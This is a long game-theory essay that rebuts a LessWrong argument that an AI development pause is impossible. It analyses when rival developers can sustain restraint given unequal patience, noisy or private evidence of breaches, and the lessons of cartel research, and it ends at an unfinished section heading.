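*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause needs four conditions: the game must continue indefinitely, compliance must be verifiable, pausing must be rational for each actor, and uncertainty must favour caution. It argues that all four fail, however dangerous superintelligence may be.

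The first argument concerns what the essay calls an absorbing state, which ends the game once anyone enters it. Beyond some level of capability, an advantage reinforces itself and the actors who are behind give in. The essay claims that the folk theorem requires a positive probability that the game never ends. If p_t is the chance that the game ends in period t, given that it has not ended earlier, then the probability that it never ends is the product of all the terms (1 − p_t). This product is zero unless the chances shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The author expects them to stay level or rise, which would make the product zero.

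The arithmetic is right, but the folk theorem has no such requirement. With a constant 2 percent chance of ending each quarter, the game is certain to end eventually, yet δ falls only from 0.9 to 0.88. The chance would have to exceed 44 percent a quarter to push δ below 0.5. A chance that doesn't shrink is therefore not enough by itself to undermine restraint. But if the chance is known to rise until developers put almost no weight on the next quarter, restraint would unravel as it does from a known last round.

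In a footnote, the author accepts that the folk theorem can accommodate a random ending and makes the stronger point that in the race to superintelligence, the game ends because a player chooses to win. This is a real obstacle in the situation the decisive-lead condition describes. The essay, however, treats winning as something a rational actor can choose in any period. When rivals see a breach within a quarter, w is only the chance that one quarter's head start is enough. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, an earlier essay by the same author, gave the winner an infinite payoff, so any w above zero defeated restraint. The later essay calls that a mistake and makes the prize "astronomically large" but finite, so the size of w matters again.

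The second argument would make w larger. The author holds that a covert project can look exactly like safety research until it crosses the threshold, so evidence of cheating never accumulates. The author also holds that the winner may consolidate its advantage before anyone finds out, in which case a breach could last many quarters. A commenter replied that it would be easy to check whether developers were refraining from building the most advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author agreed that this would be easier than monitoring software, but objected that the threshold is defined by capability, and a developer might reach it through a better method without more compute.

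The essay also uses minimax regret to argue that pausing is irrational even if its first two arguments fail. Under this rule, an actor makes the choice whose worst possible regret is smallest. A developer that pauses might regret losing everything to a secret racer, while one that races risks only the finite penalty for getting caught, so a developer should race.

The running payoffs show how much this conclusion depends on the rule. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 100, a breach that wins is worth 916 and one that fails is worth 52. Choosing restraint could therefore leave a developer 816 worse off than a breach would have, while choosing a breach could leave it at most 48 worse off than restraint. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it favours the breach even if the chance of success is one in a million. The essay defends this on the grounds that nobody can know the probabilities, but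 a developer can doubt that w is exactly 2 percent and still be confident that it is below 5 percent. The author concedes in a footnote that the conclusion is disputable if the penalty for racing is something like a nuclear war.

The essay claims that an actor can pause only if it is confident that its adversary's chance of defecting is very close to zero. With these payoffs, that condition is usually far too strict. Suppose a developer whose rival gains a decisive lead gets 0 from then on, and A thinks B either plays grim trigger or always races. If w is 3 percent, restraint is worth trying when A thinks there is at least a 16 percent chance that B plays grim trigger. If w is 5 percent, that chance must be at least 50 percent. The essay's claim is much closer to the truth if losing is catastrophic. If the loser's payoff is −100 and w is 5 percent, A must be about 91 percent sure that B plays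 grim trigger.

### If the winner loses too

The best reply to the essay came from the same commenter. The winner of the race might be the AI systems themselves, with every human country and company losing, and if time improves the odds of avoiding that, a developer that breaks the pause gets a worse outcome than if it had kept it. In the decisive-lead condition, this lowers W. If the winner has a 50 percent chance of ending up with 0 instead of 100, then W is 50 and restraint at δ = 0.9 survives a w of up to 11.6 percent, about twice the earlier limit. If disaster counts as −100, the same 50 percent chance reduces W to 0, and even a certain victory would not tempt a developer that was getting 10 a quarter from restraint. (Models in which everyone's racing adds to a shared risk go further, since the danger then also affects P and T.)

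The essay's author accepted that the prize would then be a lottery, but replied that a pause favours the most reckless defectors. This objection is serious because each developer acts on its own estimate of the danger. The highest W therefore belongs to whichever developer is least worried, and the others' fears do not restrain it. A company that trusts its own safety team more than its rivals' may well be in that position.

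The author also doubted that anyone could measure progress on safety well enough to agree that a pause was working. But visible progress would also threaten the pause. The commenter acknowledged that once people nearly know how to build such systems safely, the winner has less to fear, so W rises and the temptation to break the pause returns just before it was due to end.

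## Developers with different discount rates

So far A and B have had the same discount factor. Suppose instead that A is well funded and has δ = 0.9, while B must raise money soon and has δ = 0.4. (That is very low for a quarter, but the same problem arises at higher values if rivals need a year to respond.) On the equal terms of the running example, restraint lasts only if both developers have a discount factor of at least 0.5, and B does not. B therefore races in the first quarter, and A, if it foresees this, races too. Both end up with 4 a quarter.

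### Giving the impatient developer more

Joint restraint is worth 20 a quarter in total, and the developers can split it unequally. Suppose B receives 12 and A receives 8, while the payoffs from a breach and from a race stay at 16 and 4. B's critical discount factor falls to (16 − 12)/(16 − 4), or 1/3, and A's rises to (16 − 8)/(16 − 4), or 2/3. Both developers now meet their conditions. A gets 2 less than under equal terms, but B would not have kept those terms, so A's alternative was the race payoff of 4.

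Other splits work too. A developer keeps the bargain if restraint gives it at least T − δ(T − P), which here is 16 − 12δ. B needs at least 11.2 and A at least 5.2, which leaves 3.6 of the total 20 to bargain over.

The same method can keep a lagging developer in the bargain. In the earlier example with three developers and δ = 0.7, C broke the bargain because it got only 7 from restraint and needed 7.6. A and B get 10 each, so they could keep C in by giving it 0.3 each.

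In practice, B might get a larger compute allowance, the right to release new models some weeks before A, or a share of A's revenue. Extra compute is risky because it also helps B to race. If it raises B's payoff from a breach from 16 to 18, B's critical discount factor rises from 0.33 to 0.43, and B breaks the bargain. Money can have the same effect if B spends it on chips, but A can stop paying after a breach. However, payments between rivals would probably make the antitrust problem worse.

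Some of what A gives up may also not reach B. For example, A could lose more from a month's delay than B gains. With these numbers, A can give up as much as 4.8 and still accept the terms, while B needs only 1.2 more, so the terms can work even if B gains just a quarter of what A loses.

### The average discount factor in cartels

Economists have studied the same problem in price-fixing cartels, starting with Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*. Take n firms that sell the same product, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. The cartel charges the monopoly price and earns a total profit of 1 per period, of which firm i gets the share sᵢ. If firm i undercuts the others slightly, it takes almost the whole profit once, and a permanent price war then leaves everyone with nothing. Staying in the cartel is worth sᵢ/(1 − δᵢ), so the firm stays if

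sᵢ / (1 − δᵢ) ≥ 1, or sᵢ ≥ 1 − δᵢ.

A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 needs at least 10 percent of the market, and one with 0.4 needs 60 percent. The shares add up to 1, so the cartel is possible only if these minimum shares add up to no more than 1:

n − (δ₁ + … + δₙ) ≤ 1, or (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n ≥ (n − 1)/n.

The average discount factor must therefore be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. If the cartel insisted on equal shares, each firm's own discount factor would have to be that high. The same rule holds in the running example, where the minimum payoffs of A and B add up to at most 20 if and only if their average δ is at least 0.5, and their average is 0.65.

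Harrington established this threshold only for stationary arrangements, according to *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026). *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) removed that restriction. If the average is below the threshold, firms compete in every period of every equilibrium, so they cannot sustain a cartel by varying prices or shares over time. When firms have limited capacity, the threshold also depends on the price, and firms too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may still sustain a lower one. Similarly, developers that cannot sustain a deep slowdown might sustain a mild one, if they would gain less by breaching it.

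Obara and Zincenko also found that the most patient and the most impatient firms tend to dominate the market in the long run, and the share condition suggests why. With discount factors of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the minimum shares are 5, 10 and 40 percent. If the most patient firm, which values late profits most, takes the remaining 45 percent, it ends up with half the market, while the most impatient firm has 40 percent and the middle firm has 10 percent.

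Real cartels have used unequal terms. Ortner reports that in the cartels for beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin, larger firms gradually ceded market share to smaller ones to persuade them to join and to keep them from defecting. Ortner's model treats the leading firm as the more patient one, perhaps because it can borrow more cheaply. But the smaller firms may have had other reasons to want a larger share.

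An impatient firm needs a large share to keep to an agreement, but its hurry to agree weakens its bargaining position. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) models two firms that take turns proposing a split of the market before the cartel begins, and that propose only splits both would keep. If the firm making the first offer has a discount factor of 0.9, it gets about 71 percent of the market against a rival with a discount factor of 0.8. Against a rival with 0.4 it gets only 40 percent, because the rival would not keep to a split that gave it less than 60 percent. As a firm becomes less patient, its share therefore falls at first, then rises once the minimum it needs constrains the split.

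Agreeing on any split can be hard. Andersson quotes a survey of cartels by Levenstein and Suslow (2002), who found that bargaining problems undermined collusion much more often than secret cheating did.

### Trading early payoffs for later ones

Players who discount the future differently can also gain by trading payoffs over time, with the impatient player getting more at the start and the patient player getting more later. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that such trades usually make payoffs possible in the repeated game that no mixture of single-round payoffs could provide.

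The table compares three plans for dividing 20 between A and B every quarter. The last two columns give discounted averages, meaning the constant quarterly payoff that a developer would value as much as the plan.

| First quarter (B, A) | Every later quarter (B, A) | B's average | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8 | 12, 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 14, 6 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13 | 8.25 |
| 16, 4 | 10, 10 | 13.6 | 9.4 |

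Both developers prefer the second plan to the first, and both would keep it, since B never gets less than the 11.2 it needs. They would like the third plan even more, but from the second quarter on it is the same as the equal split, which B breaks, so A would make its concession in advance and not get the restraint it was promised.

One exception may matter for AI companies. If B is impatient only because it needs money this quarter, and its δ rises to 0.6 afterward, it will keep the equal terms from then on. The third plan therefore suits a developer that is briefly short of cash much better than one whose investors always want quick returns.

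Some trades are impossible however patient the developers are. A plan might give B 17 a quarter for a long time and 3 forever after. B may value this plan highly at the outset, but once its payoff falls to 3 it would rather race for 4, no matter how patient it is. Lehrer and Pauzner found that, for this reason, many plans that give each player more than its minmax payoff when judged from the start are not equilibria at any level of patience. A workable plan must also give each player at least its minmax payoff from every later date onwards, a requirement called sequential individual rationality.

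People seem to find such trades without much help. In experiments reported in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2024), the more impatient players got the higher payoffs first. But these were coordination games, so the subjects did not face the temptation to cheat that B faces in the second quarter.

### Folk theorems with unequal patience

*A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Takahashi, 2012) extends Lehrer and Pauzner's two-player theorem to any number of players. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs that meet the sequential requirement by some margin, as long as no two players have equivalent preferences over the whole repeated game. If two players had equivalent preferences, the others could not punish one without punishing the other.

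Different discount factors can make this condition easier to meet. The players in Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player counterexample receive identical payoffs in each round, but if they differ in patience, they rank sequences of payoffs differently. Guéron and colleagues (2011) used this to prove the folk theorem for that example, as Sugaya recounts in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs with unequal discounting* (2015).

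Sugaya himself dropped the assumption that players see each other's actions. They see only a public signal, which is evidence that looks the same to all of them and may mislead. He proved that the folk theorem still holds under three conditions:

- For any two players, the signals indicate which of them is more likely to have cheated. The group can then shift future payoffs from the suspect to the other player, instead of punishing both. A surprisingly strong model points to the developer that released it, whereas a jump in chip prices points to nobody in particular.
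- While the group punishes one player, the signals indicate whether each of the others is doing its part.
- The payoffs meet Fudenberg and Maskin's requirement on dimensions.

Earlier work used the same three conditions for equally patient players, so unequal patience alone does not require the evidence to meet any further conditions. But Sugaya's theorem describes what happens as every discount factor approaches 1 while the players' relative patience stays fixed, so it does not cover a developer with a δ of 0.4.

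### When rivals do not know each other's patience

This analysis assumes that A knows B's discount factor. But B has reasons to misrepresent it, and whether B would overstate or understate it depends on the terms.

Under equal terms, an impatient developer wants to look patient. If A believes that an impatient B is patient, A restrains and B gets 16 for a quarter instead of 4. Under unequal terms, a patient developer may want to look impatient, because a developer that seems impatient gets a larger share. Two developers with δ = 0.9 need only 5.2 each to keep the bargain. If both insist that their δ is 0.4, they demand 11.2 each, or 22.4 in total, and no bargain can meet both demands.

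Good behaviour may reveal little about patience. In *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion*, Parilina and Tampieri (2022) modelled two firms that know only their own discount factors, in a market where the temptation to cheat is sometimes low and sometimes high. A patient firm cooperates in both conditions, an impatient firm in neither, and a mildly patient firm only when the temptation is low, so the patient and mildly patient firms behave identically until the temptation is high. A mildly patient firm gains more by keeping up the pretence until then if its rival strongly believes it is patient. Because firms anticipate this, a strong belief in each other's patience can delay full cooperation or prevent it.

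For AI developers, the tempting period might be a quarter in which one of them makes a breakthrough. With the running payoffs, a developer with δ = 0.6 restrains in ordinary quarters but races when racing for a single quarter is worth more than 19. Several years of restraint without a breakthrough would not show whether a developer has δ = 0.6 or δ = 0.9.

Developers unsure of each other's patience could start with a small agreement, such as delaying one kind of release, and extend it later. In models by Watson (1999, 2002), which Parilina and Tampieri summarise, partners begin with low stakes and use that period to learn how patient the other is. This would expose a very impatient rival while little was at stake, but a mildly patient one could still go undetected.

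The developers can also choose strategies that do not depend on exact discount factors. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied strategies that remain an equilibrium for every sufficiently high discount factor. Grim trigger under equal terms qualifies because it works whenever both discount factors are at least 0.5, so A need not know whether B's is 0.6 or 0.95. The 12–8 split also qualifies, but it requires A's discount factor to be at least 2/3. The developers still have to judge who needs the extra margin when they choose a split.

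How much this robustness limits cooperation depends on what the players can see. Cavounidis and colleagues found that a folk theorem still holds when players observe each other's actions, with a somewhat different definition of the minmax payoff. With noisy public signals, players can sometimes detect cheating better by randomising between cooperation and defection. But a player randomises only if it is indifferent between the two, and the rewards that make it indifferent at one discount factor do not at another. When players have only private signals, and these are independent given the players' actions, the only robust equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round.

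### Unequal quotas without inspection

Unequal terms also need better evidence than equal ones, and the cartels that used quotas often had it. In *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) analysed a setting, consistent with the lysine and vitamin cartels, in which firms kept their prices secret but could all see how much each had sold. In the games they studied, punishing all firms alike sustained no collusion. Collusion could work if firms that sold more than their quota compensated those that sold less, which required them to know each other's sales.

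There are no public figures for compute use like those for sales, which makes unequal quotas harder to monitor than equal ones. Suppose the agreement allows B 120 units of training compute and A 80. Under equal quotas, A could at least compare B's models with its own and treat a large gap as suspicious. Under unequal quotas, A expects a gap and has to estimate how large it should be. If B uses 150 units and its model is better than A expected, B can credit its researchers, and it is unlikely to volunteer that it exceeded its quota and owes compensation. Other developers, who may not know the terms, could also mistake B's permitted lead for a breach and start racing.

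The developers could choose terms that are easier to check. If A promises to release its next model six weeks after B's, the industry can see whether it does. A cash payment is easier still to check, because B knows whether the money has arrived. But A is paying B to limit its training, and A cannot see whether B has spent the money on a larger training run.

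## When the evidence of a breach is noisy or absent

Suppose B spends A's money on a larger training run, and A can't observe any effect. A cannot punish a breach it does not notice, so B races, and so does A if it can hide a breach equally well. Patience makes no difference, because a higher δ only gives more weight to future losses, and an unnoticed breach brings no future losses to the developer that commits it.

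The same thing happens when A has plenty of evidence, but all of it is exactly as likely after a breach as under restraint. However A responds to it, B cannot make a race less likely by holding back. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a general version of this. If a deviation is profitable and leaves the probability of every signal unchanged, no equilibrium can deter it. This remains true even if a neutral mediator pools everyone's evidence and privately advises each player what to do.

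### Grim trigger with false alarms

Evidence about AI developers is more often unreliable than useless. Suppose that a warning sign visible to both developers may appear at the end of each quarter, such as a surprisingly strong model or a report of a large chip order. (Restraint is even harder to sustain when each developer has its own evidence.) The sign appears with probability p if both restrained and with a higher probability q if one of them raced. The payoffs in the running example are now averages, so a developer cannot conclude from a bad quarter that its rival cheated.

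Under grim trigger, both developers restrain until the first warning sign and race forever after, whether or not anyone has breached. Let V be the value of this arrangement, expressed as an average payoff per quarter. It satisfies

V = (1 − δ)R + δ[(1 − p)V + pP],

which gives V − P = (1 − δ)(R − P) / [1 − δ(1 − p)].

A breach adds T − R to this quarter's payoff and q − p to the chance of a race, which would lower the average payoff from V to P. A developer therefore restrains if

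(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δ(q − p)(V − P).

Substituting for V − P gives

(T − R)[1 − δ(1 − p)] ≤ δ(q − p)(R − P).

If the sign is always accurate (p = 0 and q = 1), this condition is the same as the earlier one for perfect monitoring. If the sign instead appears in 10 percent of quarters under restraint and in 50 percent after a breach, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.77.

A developer with a δ of 0.9 meets that condition easily, but a false alarm starts the race after ten quarters on average, which reduces the value of the arrangement from 10 to about 7.2. At δ = 0.99, the value falls to about 4.6. More patient developers are easier to deter, but they also care more about a permanent race that is certain to come eventually.

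Some warning signs are too weak to deter anybody. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes

q / p > (T − P) / (R − P).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the sign is after a breach than under restraint. The right-hand side is 2 in the running example. If a sign appears in 30 percent of quarters under restraint and in 60 percent after a breach, even extremely patient developers cannot use it to sustain restraint in this way, because the race would come so soon anyway that a developer might as well take the 16 first.

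### Races that end

At δ = 0.9, a permanent race is a harsher punishment than the developers need. A breach gains a developer 6 and makes a warning sign 40 percentage points more likely, so the race that follows a sign is enough to deter a breach if it reduces each developer's payoff by 15 in present value (0.4 × 15 = 6). A permanent race reduces it by about 28. A race of five quarters, followed by a return to restraint, is just long enough to deter a breach, and it raises the value of the arrangement from 7.2 to about 8.4.

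The developers cannot do much better than that. The sign also appears in 10 percent of quarters when nobody has cheated, so a punishment that costs 15 costs 1.5 a quarter on average and leaves them with 8.5. In general, the most they can get from this kind of arrangement is

R − (T − R) / (q/p − 1).

Discounting does not appear in the formula, so once developers are patient enough to sustain restraint at all, only better evidence or a smaller temptation to breach can raise this limit.

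| Sign under restraint (p) | Sign after a breach (q) | Likelihood ratio | Critical δ | Highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 0.59 | 9.25 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 0.77 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 0.97 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.91 | 6 |
| 30% | 60% | 2 | none | 4 |

The second and third rows have the same likelihood ratio and therefore the same limit. But a sign that appears after only 5 percent of breaches has to trigger a far more damaging race each time it appears, and only very patient developers care enough about such a race to be deterred by it.

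*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) introduced temporary punishments. It models a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and when the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

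In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that the others are keeping to the agreement, so they all know that a low price means weak demand. They still start the price war, because if they ignored low prices, firms could safely overproduce and the agreement would fail. During the war, each firm does best to compete as long as the others do.

Green and Porter used this to argue that recurring price wars may be part of a working cartel, contrary to the common view that they are evidence of cartels that keep failing. They thought American rail freight in the 1880s was an example. Similarly, if AI developers alternated between slow periods and bursts of racing, an outsider could easily mistake a working bargain for a series of broken ones.

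They also noted that a cartel facing noisy prices should restrict output less than a monopolist would, so that it needs fewer and shorter price wars. The same may be true of developers. Suppose a milder slowdown is worth 9.5 to each developer instead of 10, but reduces the lone racer's payoff from 16 to 13. With the 10 and 50 percent warning sign, the limit rises from 8.5 to about 8.6, so the developers do slightly better with the milder slowdown.

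*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a way to find the best arrangement without searching through every possible strategy. The method, called self-generation, starts with a set of average payoffs. To produce any payoff in the set, the players choose actions for the current period and promise each other a future payoff for each signal that might appear. The set is self-generating if all of these promises can come from the set itself and no player gains by departing from the current actions. If a self-generating set is bounded, every payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff.

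In the running example at δ = 0.9, two payoffs, 4 and 8.5, are enough if the developers can also use a public lottery. To get 4, they race now and promise 4 again whatever happens. To get 8.5, they restrain now and promise 8.5 again if no sign of a breach appears. If a sign appears, they hold a lottery with a 37 percent chance of a permanent race, and otherwise keep restraining on the same terms.

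The lottery illustrates what Pearce and colleagues call the bang-bang property. Players need to promise only the extreme payoffs in the set, so a finely graded scale of punishments adds nothing. Companies would probably not let a lottery decide whether to race forever, but the five-quarter race is worth almost as much to them as the lottery. Pearce and colleagues also proved that the set of average equilibrium payoffs never shrinks as players become more patient. So the payoff falls from 8.5 at the critical discount factor to 7.2 at δ = 0.9 because the race is kept permanent when a shorter one would be enough.

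### Evidence that points to the culprit

The single warning sign is equally likely whether A or B has raced, so the developers can only punish both. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) showed that players can avoid most of the waste from punishing everyone if the evidence distinguishes one player's deviation from another's. Its central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same odds of public signals as a deviation by the other. The folk theorem then holds even though the evidence is noisy, as it does in Sugaya's later result for unequally patient players.

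Suppose each developer has a separate sign that appears in 10 percent of quarters if it restrained and in 50 percent if it raced. A developer whose sign appears pays the other 15 at the end of the quarter. If both restrain, each expects to pay 1.5 a quarter and to receive 1.5, so both still average 10. A breach raises the expected payment by 6, from 1.5 to 7.5, which cancels the gain of 6 from racing. If a refusal to pay starts a permanent race, a developer that refuses saves 15 but loses 54 at δ = 0.9, so even a wrongly accused developer will pay.

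False alarms now move money between the developers instead of destroying value. However, each developer profits when its rival looks guilty, so it has a reason to exaggerate or invent evidence. The evidence would have to come from a source that neither developer controls.

### When checking more often makes restraint harder

Under perfect monitoring, developers that can respond sooner are easier to deter. When the evidence is noisy, quick responses can make restraint impossible.

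Suppose the developers rely on reassuring news, such as a visitor's report that a large data centre is standing idle. Suppose also that some such news arrives in 90 percent of quarters if both developers show restraint, and in 50 percent if one races. A quarter without any is then a warning sign, which occurs 10 percent of the time if both show restraint and 50 percent of the time if one races.

Now suppose that the developers choose their pace and check for news every month. If news arrives at a constant rate, a month passes without news 46 percent of the time under restraint and 79 percent of the time after a breach. The likelihood ratio drops from 5 to 1.7. All the payoffs shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio must still exceed 2, and the developers cannot sustain restraint this way, however patient they are.

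If the developers still judge each other by the whole quarter and reassuring news arrives in January, either can race in February and March without any risk of punishment. Keeping the news secret until the end of the quarter would solve this, because neither would know whether it was already safe from punishment. Sufficiently patient developers could then get about 7.2 a quarter with these numbers, ignoring discounting within the quarter.

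By contrast, alarming news is stronger evidence of a breach when it appears within a shorter period. If a sign such as a leaked document appears in 10 percent of quarters under restraint and 50 percent after a breach, the monthly figures are about 3.5 and 21 percent, and the likelihood ratio rises from 5 to 6. So developers should react quickly to alarming events but slowly to the absence of reassurance.

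Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) found that frequent action destroys cooperation when the signals are good news. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, point out that this result covers only cases where there is a single signal about everybody's conduct and the strategies treat all players alike. When each player has its own signal, Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit on cooperation does not depend on how often the players act.

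*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) shows more broadly that two firms selling the same product cannot collude at all if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and they can respond to it quickly. Unequal treatment and payments between the firms do not help, because the market price depends on their total output and so does not reveal which firm overproduced. Over a short interval, random price movements are much larger than the effect of a breach, and movements large enough to be convincing evidence are too rare to deter anyone. Developers that watched a constantly updated estimate of the whole industry's compute use would have much the same problem.

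### How much evidence patience can replace

The limit of 8.5 applies to one kind of strategy. Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result in the 2023 paper covers every Nash equilibrium, whether the evidence is public or private:

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For a single warning sign that appears with probability p when there is no deviation and q when there is one, it is (q − p)² / [p(1 − p)]. If p is 10 percent and q is 50 percent, detectability is about 1.8. Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies from period to period. All three quantities are averages over the course of play, with later periods given less weight.

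The proof starts from the fact that a player gives up a gain today only if its future payoff depends on the signals. The loss it can expect from deviating is at most the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of its future payoff. That future payoff can vary only if payoffs in later periods vary, and because of discounting, they must do so fairly soon. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up these requirements over all periods. An arrangement can provide very strong incentives in one quarter by making future payoffs depend mostly on that quarter's signals, but its incentives in other quarters will be weaker.

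To apply this to the running example, suppose the developers restrain together for a share x of the time and race together for the rest. The gain from always racing is then 6x, detectability is 1.78x, and the variance is 36x(1 − x). Putting these into the inequality and simplifying gives

1 − x ≥ (1 − δ) / (1.78δ).

At δ = 0.9, the developers must race at least 6 percent of the time, so they average no more than about 9.6. With the five-quarter races, they race about 27 percent of the time, well above this minimum.

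If the sign appears in 20 percent of quarters after a breach instead of 50 percent, detectability falls to 0.11. The inequality then rules out joint restraint at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.99 it allows restraint up to 91 percent of the time, but the sign is only twice as likely after a breach as without one, and this likelihood ratio of 2 is too low for punishments that treat both developers alike. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound depends on how strongly the evidence indicates a breach, not on whether it identifies the culprit, so meeting the bound does not guarantee cooperation.

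The inequality also shows how far patience can make up for poor evidence. It depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ, so if detectability falls by half, 1 − δ has to fall by about half as well, for example from 0.1 to 0.05. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a partial converse for public evidence made up of a separate, independent signal about each player. In that case, players can sustain almost any payoffs that improve on the equilibria of a single round, provided the ratio is high enough and no signal is too rare.

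Payoff variance is the least obvious of the three quantities. If every signal can appear with or without a breach, an agreement that gives both developers 10 every quarter has no variance and deters nothing. To deter breaches, the agreement must make some quarters worse than others, through races or payments, even when both developers comply.

### Gathering evidence before punishing

Developers could also wait for strong evidence against a rival before punishing it. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players cooperate until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is complying, and then punish forever. The paper's examples of such testing are financial audits and anti-doping authorities' long-term records of athletes' blood values, although in both cases an outside body imposes the penalty.

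In their model, players agree to choose among several actions with fixed probabilities. They see each other's actions but not the probabilities, so a single action may be weak evidence of a breach. Developers who cannot observe a rival's training at all face a harder problem. But the method also suits a warning sign that appears with a known probability when the rival is showing restraint.

One version of the test keeps a running score. Applied to the 10 and 50 percent warning sign, the score starts at 1. It is multiplied by 5 after each quarter with a sign (0.5/0.1) and by about 0.56 after each quarter without one (0.5/0.9). The developers race once it reaches 20. If both restrain, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Under grim trigger, by contrast, a false alarm was certain to come eventually. (Capitaine and colleagues do not assume that players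 know the odds after a deviation, so their test estimates them from past behaviour.)

This caution delays detection. A developer that races from the start and never stops goes undetected for about seven quarters on average. Under Capitaine and colleagues' condition, roughly δ⁷, instead of δ, must then reach 0.5, which requires a δ of about 0.91. Adding players lengthens the delay, because each additional test is another chance of a false alarm, so every test has to be stricter.

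A developer can also exploit its own good record. After five years of restraint the score will typically be far below 1, so a developer that then starts racing can expect to race for more than five years before the score reaches 20. Capitaine and colleagues prove that this version works only against players who deviate in the same way from the beginning. The result is a Nash equilibrium that need not be subgame-perfect.

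The other version divides the game into blocks and judges each block separately, so a good record doesn't carry over to the next block. Suppose the developers review every eight quarters and race forever if they count three or more warning signs in that block. If both restrain, the chance of a false alarm is about 4 percent per review, or roughly one every 50 years. The review has about an 86 percent chance of catching a developer that raced throughout the block, which is enough to deter such a developer if δ is at least about 0.93. At δ = 0.95, the arrangement is worth about 9.6.

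This exceeds the limit of 8.5 because it is only an approximate equilibrium. A developer with no warning signs after six quarters can race in the last two without risk, since two signs would not be enough to trigger the race. Capitaine and colleagues allow for this by requiring only that no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating, except after unlikely histories. They show that these gains become negligible when the blocks are long and the players are patient enough. But with eight-quarter blocks, a developer that has shown restraint for six quarters has no warning signs more than half the time, and could then train at full speed for six months unpunished.

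## When each developer has its own evidence

Both developers could see the warning signs discussed so far. But much of what AI companies learn about each other reaches only one of them. A might hear from a supplier that B has ordered a great many chips, while B notices that A is hiring engineers who run large training jobs. Game theorists call this private monitoring. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) says these games are difficult because the players lack common information. A has to judge what B did and guess what B has seen, because what B has seen determines what B will do next.

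### Why a private warning goes unpunished

Suppose A and B both play grim trigger, and each privately receives a signal about the other at the end of every quarter. The signals are wrong only 1 percent of the time, and they are independent, so A learns nothing about B's signal from its own. After the first quarter, A receives a warning. Under grim trigger, A should now race forever.

But A knows that a rival playing grim trigger restrains in the first quarter, so the warning must be a false alarm. There is also a 99 percent chance that B received no warning about A and will restrain again. At δ = 0.9, A can expect about 52 in total if it starts racing and about 91 if it ignores this warning and plays grim trigger from then on, so it ignores the warning. B can foresee this, so it can race in the first quarter and gain 6 without being punished. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel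 and Samuelson, 2023) points out that greater accuracy does not make grim trigger work as long as some error remains.

If the warning were public, A would race even though it knew B was innocent, because B would have seen the warning too and would be about to race. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel behave the same way.

So A must be fairly sure that B is about to race before it will race itself. If all later signals are accurate, the earlier calculation of when restraint is worth trying also applies here, and at δ = 0.9 A acts on a warning only if it is at least 94 percent sure that B will race. The threshold is 50 percent at δ = 0.6 and about 8 percent at δ = 0.51. A more patient developer is easier to deter from a breach, but it is also more reluctant to start a race on evidence its rival may not share.

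Matsushima (1991), in *On the theory of repeated games with private information*, proved a general version of the negative result. As Jehiel and Samuelson summarise it, the result holds when signals are independent, players do not randomise, and each player acts the same way after any two histories that leave it with the same beliefs about what its rivals have seen. Under these conditions, the players play an equilibrium of the single round in every period, which here means racing. If A knows what B did in the first quarter, A's own signal doesn't change its beliefs about what B has seen, so A does the same in the second quarter with or without a warning. The same reasoning applies to every later quarter. Since signals never affect conduct, no developer has a reason to show restraint.

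Later work escapes this result by dropping one or more of the conditions.

### Signals that nearly everyone shares

Independence is the least realistic condition. If A and B read the same report about B's new data centre, A can be confident that B knows what A has read. Mailath and Morris (2006) found in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* that when private signals are almost the same for everyone, players can always coordinate if their strategies depend only on a fixed number of recent signals. If developers look back only four quarters, a warning that A noticed and B missed stops mattering after a year. Under grim trigger, the same warning could leave them with different beliefs about whether the race had started.

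This approach suits evidence that developers might interpret slightly differently, such as a published test of a rival's model. It helps little when the evidence is a tip from a single informant.

### Starting with some doubt

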